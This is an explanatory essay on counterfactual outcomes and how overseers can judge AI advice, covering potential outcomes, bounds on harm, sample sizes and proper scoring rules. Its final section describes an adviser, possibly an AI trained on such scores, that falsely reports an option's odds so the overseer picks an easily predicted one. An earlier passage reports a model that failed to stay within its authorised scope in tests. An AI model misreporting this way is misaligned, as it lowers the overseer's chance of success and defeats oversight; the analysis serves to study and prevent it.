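# Counterfactual outcomes and the checking of AI advice and decisions

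## Why the result of a decision does not show whether the advice was good

Judging advice by its results requires comparing what happened after someone took it with what would have happened otherwise. The latter is a *counterfactual outcome*, the result of an option that nobody took, so nobody could observe it. Doctors, generals and investors have long faced this difficulty. It now concerns AI systems too, because people bring them so many decisions. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) cites a figure from OpenAI that hundreds of millions of people a week consult its chatbot, ChatGPT, about wellness alone. The *adviser* is the person or AI system that recommends an option, the *decision-maker* is the one who chooses, and the *overseer* is the one who judges whether the advice or the decision was good.

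One of the people in that report is Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York. She woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs and asked ChatGPT about them. By her account, it replied, "You need immediate evaluation for possible bleeding risk." Doctors eventually diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare autoimmune disorder that can lower platelet counts and increase bleeding. Crystal believes she might have reached the emergency room too late without ChatGPT's insistence.

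That advice was probably good, but the outcome is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Nobody saw what would have happened if ChatGPT had suggested waiting a day. Crystal might have bled badly, or she might have grown worried, gone to hospital the next morning and received the same diagnosis with no harm done. The actual outcome was also partly luck, because red spots can have many causes and hers turned out to be a rare one that made hurrying worthwhile.

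Advice can lead to a good result purely by luck. In September 2025, Tammy Carvey of Wyandotte, Michigan, asked ChatGPT for a set of Powerball numbers and won $100,000 with them (Boston 25 News, 2025). Lottery officials pointed out that the draws are random and that no AI tool can predict them. The counterfactual outcomes are known in this case. Carvey's choice of numbers did not affect the draw, so anyone can look up what another set would have won, and nearly every set would have won nothing. An overseer can see that ChatGPT's numbers did far better than the alternatives and still have no reason to ask it for numbers the next week, because knowing the counterfactual outcome does not make the observed one any less a matter of luck.

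### Potential outcomes

Statisticians represent the missing result with a symbol. For a single case with two options, the recommended one and an alternative, Y(1) is the result the case would have under the recommended option, and Y(0) is the result it would have under the alternative. Both are called *potential outcomes*, and both are defined for the case whichever option the decision-maker takes. The effect of choosing the recommended option instead of the alternative in that case is Y(1) − Y(0).

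Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, illustrate this with a headache and an aspirin. The headache might go away only with the aspirin, stay either way, go away either way, or go away only without the aspirin. Someone who takes the aspirin and feels better an hour later has ruled out two of these four possibilities. Either the aspirin cured the headache or the headache was going away anyway, and feeling better does not show which. Burt Rosen, a cancer patient whom Michigan Public also interviewed, is in much the same position. He told an AI system about migraines after sleeping, it suggested two pillows instead of one, and the headaches disappeared.

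Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" for the fact that nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) on the same unit, and therefore nobody can observe the effect on that unit. A "unit" is one person or thing at one time. If a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then sits a test, nobody can see the score the same child would have had after the standard programme.

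Holland stressed the word "observe" because people can know things they have not observed. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure that it would otherwise have stayed dark. They are assuming that the lamp would not have come on by itself, and they would lose that confidence if it had been flickering all evening. Holland's two general ways around the problem, assuming that cases are alike and averaging over many cases, both depend on assumptions of this sort.

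The effect of advice in a single case is therefore well defined, since a person either would or would not have been better off ignoring it, but an overseer cannot observe that effect. Babichenko (2026) notes in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* that when a decision goes badly, its defenders can always reply that the alternative would have gone worse, and no observation will settle the matter.

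### Right advice that fails

Suppose that, for a certain kind of case, option A succeeds 70% of the time and option B succeeds 50% of the time, and nobody can know anything more about the individual case beforehand. A is then always the right advice, even though it fails 30% of the time.

How often would B have done better? If the two results are independent, so that A's success in a case has no bearing on whether B would have succeeded in it, one multiplies the chances:

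| | B would succeed | B would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **A would succeed** | 35% | 35% |
| **A would fail** | 15% | 15% |

In 15% of cases, A fails where B would have succeeded. Those decision-makers followed the best available advice and would have been better off ignoring it. In half of all cases, the choice makes no difference. The advice helps in the remaining 35%, where A succeeds and B would have failed. A's average advantage of 20 points is the difference between 35% and 15%.

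The table assumes that A's and B's outcomes are independent. With the same success rates of 70% for A and 50% for B, the share of cases in which A fails and B would have succeeded could be as low as zero (if A works wherever B does) or as high as 30% (if B would have succeeded every time A failed). Past results wouldn't show where in this range the true share lies, because no case shows the outcomes of both options.

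Suppose an overseer sees one result and wants to know whether the adviser is a good one, who recommends the 70% option, or a bad one, who recommends the 50% option. A success has probability 0.7 under the good adviser and 0.5 under the bad one, so it favours the good adviser by only 1.4 to 1. If the overseer began at even odds, a success should raise the estimated chance that the adviser is good to about 58%. A failure, which has probability 0.3 under the good adviser and 0.5 under the bad one, should lower it to about 38%. Neither figure would justify hiring or firing the adviser. Real overseers can usually infer even less from one result, because they seldom know the two success rates.

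For this reason, decision analysts separate *decision quality*, which is how good a choice was given what could be known at the time, from how the choice turned out. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is "a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds (quoted in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 1988). People who know the result find it hard to judge a decision this way, and letting the result sway their rating when it adds no relevant information is called *outcome bias*. The separation is also practical, because results may take years to arrive and managers want to know at once whether a decision is good, as ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) points out.

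### Four questions inside "did the advice work?"

When people ask whether advice worked, they may be asking whether the advice was sound, whether the decision was sound, whether the advice changed the decision, or whether that change helped.

The numbers ChatGPT gave Carvey for her lottery ticket were worthless as a prediction. She decided to buy the ticket because the jackpot had passed $1 billion, and ChatGPT's numbers made that decision neither wiser nor more foolish. But the advice presumably changed which numbers she played, and that change left her $100,000 better off.

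Sound advice and sound decisions also do not always go together in more ordinary settings. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a study by Andrew Bean of Oxford University and others in which only 43% of users made the correct decision about what to do next, such as whether to go to the emergency room. Two users described the same emergency in slightly different words. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the AI's advice was to go to the emergency room at once. The other left that phrase out, and the AI's advice was to take aspirin and stay home, even though the condition was life-threatening.

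Given only what the second user typed, the aspirin advice may have been sound. But the quality of a decision depends on what could be known, and a doctor, as Bean says, would have asked about symptoms the patient had not thought to mention. It seems fair to fault the adviser for not asking. A user who then stayed home, with no reason to doubt the answer, might have made a reasonable decision based on bad advice.

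Whether the advice changed the decision is also a counterfactual question. *Triage Score* (2026), whose main example is a judge who receives an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others, uses D(1) for the decision the judge would make with the recommendation and D(0) for the decision the same judge would make without it. Only one of the two happens in any one case. If D(1) and D(0) are the same, the advice deserves neither credit nor blame for the result, however sound it was (assuming it acts only through the decision). If they differ, the effect of the advice is the difference between the results of the two decisions, Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)). An overseer looking at an advised case can see neither the unaided decision nor the result it would have led to. In Crystal's case, the only evidence about D(0) is her own guess that she might not have gone in time.

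In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) consider clinicians who use AI to look for cancer in medical images. They sort cases by whether cancer is present, what the clinician judges with the AI, and what the same clinician would have judged alone. In their example, which uses invented numbers, the clinician is right in 80% of cases with the AI and 76.5% without it. The AI changes the judgement in 19.5% of cases, for the better in 11.5% and for the worse in 8%. An overseer who credited the AI with every correct reading would therefore be wrong about roughly six in seven of them, because the clinician would have got those right alone.

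The cases an overseer hears about are not a fair sample either. Lehner and Yeo suppose that a review would uncover 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI but only 1% of those found because of it, since a missed cancer sets off an inquiry and a correct diagnosis doesn't. They give a real example from self-driving cars. In September 2023 a report found that Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco had far fewer accidents than comparable human-driven taxis, and 94% fewer in which the taxi was at fault. About a week later a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Lehner and Yeo argue that a human driver would not have made that mistake. California withdrew Cruise's licence. Nobody could identify the people who would have been hurt in the accidents that the robotaxis had avoided.

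A team that doesn't examine its successes can miss its bad habits. Amstat News (2026) describes a team that deferred to a model's prediction and got a good result, but still asks whether the team should have understood the prediction better before relying on it. The article warns that a team is most likely to repeat a shaky process the next year if it led to a good result.

### Why a proof is different

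Almost none of this applies to a formal mathematical proof. In Lean, a proof assistant, the author writes the argument in a computer-readable language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and established results. Whether the proof is valid depends only on the proof itself, so checking it doesn't require waiting for an event, and luck doesn't affect the result.

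It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. The strictest procedure in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* is meant for proofs from sources that might be trying to cheat, and the manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among these. The overseer writes down the theorem in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays its steps through one or more checkers, and confirms that it proves the overseer's theorem. The overseer can do this even if they could never have found the proof themselves. According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), people then only need to review whether the proof passed and whether the formal statement is the one they meant.

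Checking that last condition takes work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September 2026. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took 17 hours. Independent mathematical review, which includes checking whether the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim, was still incomplete when they wrote the paper.

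Checkers can also have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to their account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. People found even this error by inspecting the proof and the program.

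Advice such as "Go to the emergency room" can be proved only in part. If option A succeeds 70% of the time and option B 50%, and the person wants to succeed, it follows by arithmetic that A is the better choice, and a machine could check that step. But the success rates are claims about the world that proof alone cannot establish, and an adviser can get them wrong without making an error of logic.

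### When the adviser knows more than the overseer

An overseer who knows everything the adviser knew can ignore the result and judge the advice by the stakes and odds at the time. In Baron and Hershey's account, the result can be fair evidence when the decision-maker had information that the judge lacks, because it is a clue to what the decision-maker knew. They think it is most useful when the judge has little else to go on, and especially when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

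A capable AI adviser could put its overseer in this position. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who set AI agents to work on research problems in their own and neighbouring fields, report that they lack the time, and for some results perhaps the ability, to decide which results to trust. Their agents' output included some machine-checked proofs, but practical advice may come with no comparable check.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, an AI recommends B, the 50% option, over the 70% option. It may have noticed something about this case that raises B's chances to 90%, or it may be mistaken. Either way, the recommendation looks wrong to an overseer who knows only the general rates. Success is less than twice as likely if the AI was well informed as if it was mistaken (90% against 50%). Failure is five times as likely if the AI was mistaken (50% against 10%), but B would still fail one time in ten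 even if the AI was well informed.

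## What outcome data can establish in theory

An overseer who learns little from one result can gather more. What those results establish together depends on how the cases relate to one another. Holland described two ways of relating them, which he called the scientific solution and the statistical solution.

### Holland's two solutions

The scientific solution is to use another case in place of the missing one. One way is to try both options on the same thing at different times. For example, a programmer who takes an AI's suggestion for speeding up a program can time the new version, then restore the old one and time that. This assumes *temporal stability*, meaning that an option's result does not depend on when someone tries it, and *causal transience*, meaning that trying one option does not change the later result of the other. Another way is to try each option on a different thing and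 assume that both things would respond identically to either option, which Holland calls *unit homogeneity*. Laboratory scientists can make this assumption plausible, but not prove it, by preparing specimens that match in every respect they think relevant.

These assumptions suit programs better than people. Burt Rosen, whose headaches stopped after an AI suggested a second pillow, could alternate between one pillow and two for a month. But Imbens and Rubin would count each night as a separate unit. They consider it a fundamental mistake to treat a person at two different times as one unit, because the person's sensitivity or the severity of the headache may have changed. Bethany Crystal could not run even this kind of test, because she had gone to hospital and could not repeat the same afternoon at home.

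In the statistical solution, the overseer estimates the *average effect*, which is the mean difference between two options' potential outcomes over a group of cases, rather than the effect in a single case. The mean of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), so the overseer can estimate the two means from different people, and nobody has to take both options.

A comparison of outcomes can mislead if the people in each group differed to begin with. If people mostly follow an AI's advice to go to hospital when they already feel very ill, those who go may fare worse than those who stay at home, even if going helps everyone. Tossing a coin to decide who goes removes this problem, because the result has nothing to do with how ill anyone is. The two groups then have the same potential outcomes on average, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The difference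 between their observed outcomes therefore estimates the average effect of going to hospital.

Random assignment still leaves some assumptions in place, such as that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Imbens and Rubin point out that if one person's aspirin could affect another's headache, each of the two has four potential outcomes instead of two. AI advice can have this problem too. A side street that saves one driver ten minutes may save no time once an AI sends every driver down it.

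The average effect may also be a poor guide to any one case. Holland notes that it applies to everyone only if the effect is the same for everyone, an assumption he calls *constant effect*. An overseer can partly check this assumption by splitting the cases into subgroups. If the average effect differs between subgroups, the assumption is false, but equal averages don't prove it true. When the only possible results are success and failure, the effect on one person must be +1, 0 or −1, so an average effect of 10 percentage points is a mixture of these values and not the effect on any one person.

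### How many people the advice harmed

The same average effect can come from different mixtures of individual effects. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a randomised trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. The trial's results would be the same either way, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug for mild pain relief would care which was true.

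A trial does limit the mixture. Suppose 60% of people succeed when they follow some advice and 50% succeed when they don't. Call people "helped" if they succeed only with the advice and "harmed" if they succeed only without it.

- The 60% consists of the people who would succeed either way plus the people helped.
- The 50% consists of the people who would succeed either way plus the people harmed.
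- Subtracting, the share helped exceeds the share harmed by exactly 10 points.

Everyone harmed is among the 40% who fail with the advice, so the share harmed cannot exceed 40%. Nothing stops it from being zero. Between 0% and 40% of people are therefore harmed, and between 10% and 50% are helped. Both extremes fit the trial perfectly:

| | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
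| Succeed either way | 50% | 10% |
| Helped | 10% | 50% |
| Harmed | 0% | 40% |
| Fail either way | 40% | 0% |

A larger sample would not narrow the range of possible values for the share of people harmed. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proves that data determine this share only in degenerate cases, where for almost every kind of person at least one option has a result that is certain.

Knowing more about each person helps. Suppose the people in the trial come in two equally common types. Among the first type, 90% succeed with the advice and 50% without it. Among the second, 30% succeed with it and 50% without it. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%, but applying the same reasoning within each type shows that the advice harms 0% to 10% of the first type and 20% to 50% of the second. Across both types, it harms between 10% and 30% of people. The overseer could not have learned from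 the overall rates alone that the advice harms at least 10%.

The more useful finding is that the second type should get different advice, which would raise the overall success rate to 70%. Even then, by Kallus's formula for the best possible policy, the share of people who would have done better with the other option could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

### Records without random assignment

Most records of past advice come from people who chose whether to follow it. Suppose 1,000 people received a recommendation. Of the 700 who followed it, 560 succeeded (80%), and of the 300 who didn't, 180 succeeded (60%). The advice might have caused the 20-point gap, or the people who followed it might have been more likely to succeed anyway.

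Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990) shows what outcome data can establish without any assumptions about why people chose as they did. The econometrics post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) explains that the method replaces each missing average with its lowest possible value, then its highest. If all 1,000 people had followed the recommendation, the 700 who did would still have had their 560 successes, and the other 300 would have added between 0 and 300, so the success rate would have been between 56% and 86%. If nobody had followed it, the same reasoning gives a rate between 18% and 88%. The average effect is therefore between −32 points (56 − 88) and +68 points (86 − 18).

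For success-or-failure outcomes, that range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. Before seeing any records, the overseer knew only that the effect was between −100 and +100 points. The records have therefore halved the range of possible effects, but they don't show whether the advice helps or harms. In a guide to such bounds, Yasenov calls Manski's the natural starting point because they assume almost nothing except that outcomes have a minimum and a maximum.

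Anyone who reports a narrower range from records like these has added an assumption, which may be a good one. For example, if the advice could not have made anyone worse off, the range shrinks to between 0 and +68 points. The extra precision comes from the assumption, so the overseer should judge the narrower range by how believable the assumption is. The problem is worse with selective labels, where the decision determines whether anyone records an outcome.

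### Whether hidden counterfactuals should guide decisions

Mueller and Pearl argue that an overseer can sometimes do much better by combining a trial with records of free choice. In their invented example, a trial of a drug for a deadly disease gives practically identical results for men and women. A later survey finds that 70% of each sex choose to take the drug, but the survival rates of those who choose it differ:

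| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survive with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Trial: survive without it | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: drug-choosers who survive | 70% | 27% |
| Survey: drug-avoiders who survive | 70% | 70% |

Among men in the survey, 70% chose the drug and 70% of those survived, so 49% of all men both chose the drug and survived. The trial implies that only 49% of men would survive if all of them took it. The men who chose the drug and survived already make up that 49%, so all the men who avoided it would have died if they had taken it. But 70% of the avoiders survived without it. The drug would have killed these men, who are 21% of the total. They are also the only men who would survive if nobody took the drug, so the drug saved the 49% who chose it and survived.

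The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. By the same steps, it saves 28% of women and kills none. The trial alone could not have revealed this difference between men and women. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but that a man has a serious risk to consider.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". In their simplest objection, a doctor knows only that the patient is a man, with a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it. A cautious doctor might insist that the chance of benefit be at least three times the chance of harm. Here those chances are also 49% and 21%, so that doctor would withhold the drug, and survival in a large group of such men would fall from 49% to 21%. A criterion based on hidden counterfactuals adds nothing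 if it leads to the same decision as comparing survival rates, and more patients die if it leads to a different one.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that anyone could do the calculation in practice, because it requires the trial and the survey to cover the same kind of people. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, in which patients taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in two sub-studies with nearly identical protocols. A trial and a survey would normally differ more than those sub-studies did. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge in a footnote that clinical experts rarely assume a treatment works identically inside and outside a trial. Dawid and Senn's most fundamental objection is that, unless the universe is fully deterministic, they see no reason to think there is any fact about what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment.

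Dawid and Senn's arithmetic is hard to dispute for the choice facing that one man. But the men's own preferences separated those the drug would save from those it would kill, so a doctor who asked each man what he wanted and followed that preference would see 70% survive, as in the survey. Dawid and Senn do not object to this, because the doctor can observe the preference before choosing. Mueller and Pearl want researchers to look for markers of this kind, and the dispute matters most when nobody can find one.

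Part of the disagreement is about what "harm" means. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish *counterfactual harm*, where a patient ends up worse off than they would have been under the alternative, from *interventionist harm*, where the treatment's expected outcome, given the patient's known characteristics, was worse than the alternative's. Researchers can estimate interventionist harm from a trial. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical practice is often closer to the interventionist definition, since a doctor who prescribes a treatment that trials found no worse on average has met the usual standard of care, even if some patients would have done better without it.

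Giving extra weight to counterfactual harm can lead to strange choices. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) compare two guns, which kill with probability 1/6 and 1/7. Anyone forced to play would switch from the first to the second. But if the two results are independent, switching kills someone who would have lived in 5 cases out of 42 and saves someone who would have died in 6 out of 42. A rule that gives each death caused twice the weight of each death prevented therefore favours keeping the deadlier gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating the chance of survival as the person's outcome when the randomness comes from the spin of the cylinder. They would still allow the rule where the result depends on a fixed trait, such as a gene that makes a snakebite antidote fail.

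Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can lead to a reasonable choice in another setting. In their example, 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would avoid it under cash bail, with bail preventing rearrest for about 14% and causing it for about 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm could sensibly choose release. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences are consistent if they are defined over all the potential outcomes together. But comparing options two at a time, by whether switching is more likely to help a patient or to harm one, can still produce a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct three tuberculosis treatments where B looks at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and A better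 than C. Ranking the treatments by their expected utility, with no counterfactual comparison, cannot produce such a cycle.

Koch and colleagues may well be right that the preferences are coherent, but an overseer still has to estimate the expected value of a counterfactual criterion. They report that data can determine this value only if the criterion is additive, meaning roughly that it scores each potential outcome separately and adds up the scores. According to the companion paper *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025), when there are two options, every additive criterion ranks policies exactly as some ordinary criterion does. So an overseer who compares two options and relies only on data gains nothing from using a counterfactual criterion. An overseer who uses a non-additive criterion will generally have to guess where the share harmed falls within its bounds.

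### How many cases it takes to rule out luck

So far the success rates have been known exactly. In practice an overseer sees a limited number of cases, so the observed rates differ from the true rates by chance. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂ and each group has n cases, the standard deviation of the difference between the observed rates is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n.

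By convention, researchers take a difference seriously if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which happens about 5% of the time when there is no true difference (a two-sided 5% test). To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond it, making 2.80 in all. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard deviations and solving for n gives the usual formula:

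n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For success rates of 55% and 50%, the bracket is 0.2475 + 0.25 = 0.4975 and the squared difference is 0.0025. The answer is about 1,560 cases in each group, or 3,120 altogether. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

| True success rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | about 90 |
| 60% and 50% | about 385 |
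| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 |
| 51% and 50% | about 39,200 |

Few people who rely on an adviser see 1,560 comparable cases. If two advisers with true success rates of 55% and 50% each handle 100 similar cases, the worse adviser will have the better record about 22% of the time.

Evaluating advice is harder than evaluating the options, because people often would have chosen the recommended option anyway. Suppose the recommended option succeeds 55% of the time and the alternative 50%, but 80% of decision-makers would pick the recommended option without advice. The group without advice then succeeds 54% of the time, against 55% for a group that always follows it. Detecting that one-point difference takes about 38,900 cases in each group, even though the recommended option is five points better than the alternative.

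### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Luck makes comparisons less precise, and it also skews results in a predictable direction when someone picks the option with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler show in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) that we should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average).

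Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options whose true value is zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. Each is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because an option usually ranks first partly through a lucky error. Someone who chooses that option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their original figures after finding an error in their simulation, but this pattern remained.

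The same thing happens to an overseer who picks an adviser by its record. Suppose ten AI systems each advise on 100 cases, and all of them have a true success rate of 50%. The best of the ten records will average about 58%. If the overseer chooses that system, its success rate over the next 100 cases will average 50%, and the system may seem to have deteriorated.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to move noisier estimates further. If true success rates vary between systems with a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%, and chance error in a 100-case record also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the right correction is to move the estimate halfway to 50%. A record of 58% then suggests a true rate of about 54%.

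An AI that compares twenty plans and recommends the one with the highest predicted profit will tend to overpredict that plan's profit, even if it predicts honestly. An overseer should therefore treat a profit below the forecast as evidence of exaggeration only if the gap is larger than the selection would produce. This check doesn't require a counterfactual outcome, since the forecast and the result are both for the plan that somebody carried out.

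### One-off and preventive decisions

Some decisions are made only once, such as whether a company merges or a government signs a treaty. There is no second group to compare, and no reason to think that another company's merger would have gone the same way.

An overseer could instead try to average over many different one-off decisions. Holland's definition doesn't require the cases to resemble each other, so if an adviser made 3,000 unrelated recommendations and a coin flip decided which ones people followed, the average effect of following them would be well defined. But when the stakes differ greatly, a single case can dominate the average. If 2,999 of the recommendations are about lunch and one is about shutting down a reactor, the average depends almost entirely on the reactor decision, which few people would leave to a coin flip.

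Outcomes also provide little evidence about whether advice to prevent a rare event was right. Suppose an adviser recommends a costly repair because there is a 2% chance of a serious accident this year, and the owner agrees. The probability of a year without an accident is 100% if the repair works perfectly and 98% if it was useless. After one such year, an overseer who was 50% confident that the repair worked should be about 50.5% confident. Even if the adviser was right, each further year without an accident would raise that confidence only slightly.

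Comparing similar cases helps only if there are a great many of them. By the same formula, telling an accident rate of 2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 cases in each group. And if nearly everyone takes the precaution, there are few people without it to compare them with. Successful warnings can even count against the person who gave them. If an adviser warns that a bridge will probably fail unless engineers close it, and they close it and it stands, a careless reviewer may record the warning as a false alarm.

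OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026. According to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it shelved the planned October public release of its AI model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Without a public release, there can be no incident involving the public model, so an October without one can't show whether the decision was wise or needless. A later release with better safeguards wouldn't show what would have happened in October either, because both the system and the circumstances would have changed.

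Before deciding whether to release a model, though, a developer can run it thousands of times on test tasks and measure how often it exceeds its authority, with a margin of error calculated from the sample size. To infer from that rate what would have happened after release, the developer must assume that the model would behave with the public much as it does in testing. This is Holland's unit homogeneity assumption again, and nobody can check it while the model remains unreleased.

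## Incentives for an adviser scored only on the option chosen

An adviser that knows how the overseer will score it may change its report to improve its score. This affects people paid for accurate forecasts, and it could affect AI systems trained by rewarding accuracy. When the forecast determines which option the overseer tries, the adviser can sometimes score better by steering the overseer towards an option whose result is easy to predict.

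### Steering the choice

A *scoring rule* turns a probability forecast and an observed outcome into a score. It is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the adviser's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that paying an expert $5 whatever happens is proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

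Squared error is strictly proper. An adviser who forecasts success with probability r receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the option succeeds and r² if it fails. If the adviser's true belief is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second term is zero only when r equals p. The adviser therefore does best by reporting honestly, as long as the outcome is observed whatever the adviser reports.

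Suppose an adviser believes that option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.1. The overseer picks the option with the higher forecast, sees its result, and applies the squared-error penalty only to that forecast.

| Report on A | Report on B | Option tried | Expected penalty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.09 | 10% |

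If the adviser falsely reports that A has a 5% chance of success, the overseer chooses B. This cuts the adviser's expected penalty by more than half and lowers the overseer's chance of success from 60% to 10%. No outcome exposes the false report, because the overseer never tries A. Checking the adviser's accuracy wouldn't expose it either, because over 1,000 such decisions B would succeed about 100 times, as the adviser forecast.

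The adviser's false reports in this example come from the term p(1 − p), not from any preference against A. This term is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1, so an option that is sure to fail scores as well as one that is sure to succeed. Training an AI system on this score could produce the same false reports even if no one intended it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

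Rewarding the adviser for improving on an earlier forecast has a different flaw. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's true chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert gives 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

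### Giving every option a chance

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can make full honesty strictly best if the overseer's choice follows from the report with certainty. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended this result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. Their theorem covers advisers who report in turn, with the choice based on the final forecasts. Some scoring rule makes honesty strictly best for each adviser if and only if the *decision rule*, the procedure that turns a report into a choice, has *full support*, meaning that it gives every option a positive chance whatever the report.

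To see why full support is enough, let φ(a) be the probability that the overseer tries option a. Take any strictly proper scoring rule, and divide the score for the option tried by its probability of being tried. The adviser's expected score is then a sum over the options, in which each term is

φ(a) × (expected score for the forecast on a) ÷ φ(a)

The two φ(a)s cancel, leaving the score the adviser would expect if the overseer tried every option and scored every forecast. Only an honest forecast maximises each term, so the adviser can maximise the sum only by forecasting every option honestly, and it gains nothing by steering the choice.

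Suppose the overseer in the earlier example takes the option with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. The honest adviser's expected penalty is 0.24 for A plus 0.09 for B, or 0.33. An adviser who falsely reports 0.05 for A expects 0.24 + (0.05 − 0.6)² = 0.54 for A and 0.09 for B, or about 0.63 in total, so the lie now nearly doubles the expected penalty.

To prove the other direction, suppose the overseer will never try option A, and two advisers agree about everything except A. Any report then has the same expected score for both advisers, so a report that is best for one is also best for the other. Because their honest reports differ on A, that report can't be honest for both.

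When there is only one adviser, the 2014 paper allows a small exception. A decision rule may exclude an option after certain reports, as long as there are other reports, arbitrarily close to each of them, after which every option has some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception is useful in practice.

The overseer is like a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which question it will be, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by choosing the question at random and giving more weight to questions that were unlikely to be chosen. Statisticians use the same weighting to correct for selection bias in records of past decisions.

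### What the randomisation costs

The overseer must sometimes take an option that looks worse. In the example, taking B once in every hundred decisions lowers the average success rate only from 60% to 59.5%. That is a small loss if failures do little harm, but few doctors would send home one in every hundred patients with Bethany Crystal's symptoms to keep an adviser honest. Chen and colleagues admit that the requirement is a practical problem even for a manager choosing between two software developers, because it is "simply not credible" that the manager would risk hiring the slower one.

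Lowering the chance of taking the worse option makes the scores more extreme. If that chance is 1%, the overseer multiplies the score by 100 when it takes that option. If the honest adviser gives B a 10% chance of succeeding, and the overseer tries B and it succeeds, the penalty is 81, although the adviser did nothing wrong. When the overseer tries A, the penalty is never more than about 0.36.

An adviser who lies may also go undetected. Over 100 decisions, there is a 37% chance that the overseer never tries A, the option the adviser lied about. The dishonest adviser then looks better, with an average penalty of about 0.09, compared with about 0.24 for an honest adviser whose less-favoured option also never came up. The deterrent is the rare penalty of about 90 when the overseer tries A and it succeeds. This works only if the adviser cares about its expected score and cannot avoid bearing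 a large loss.

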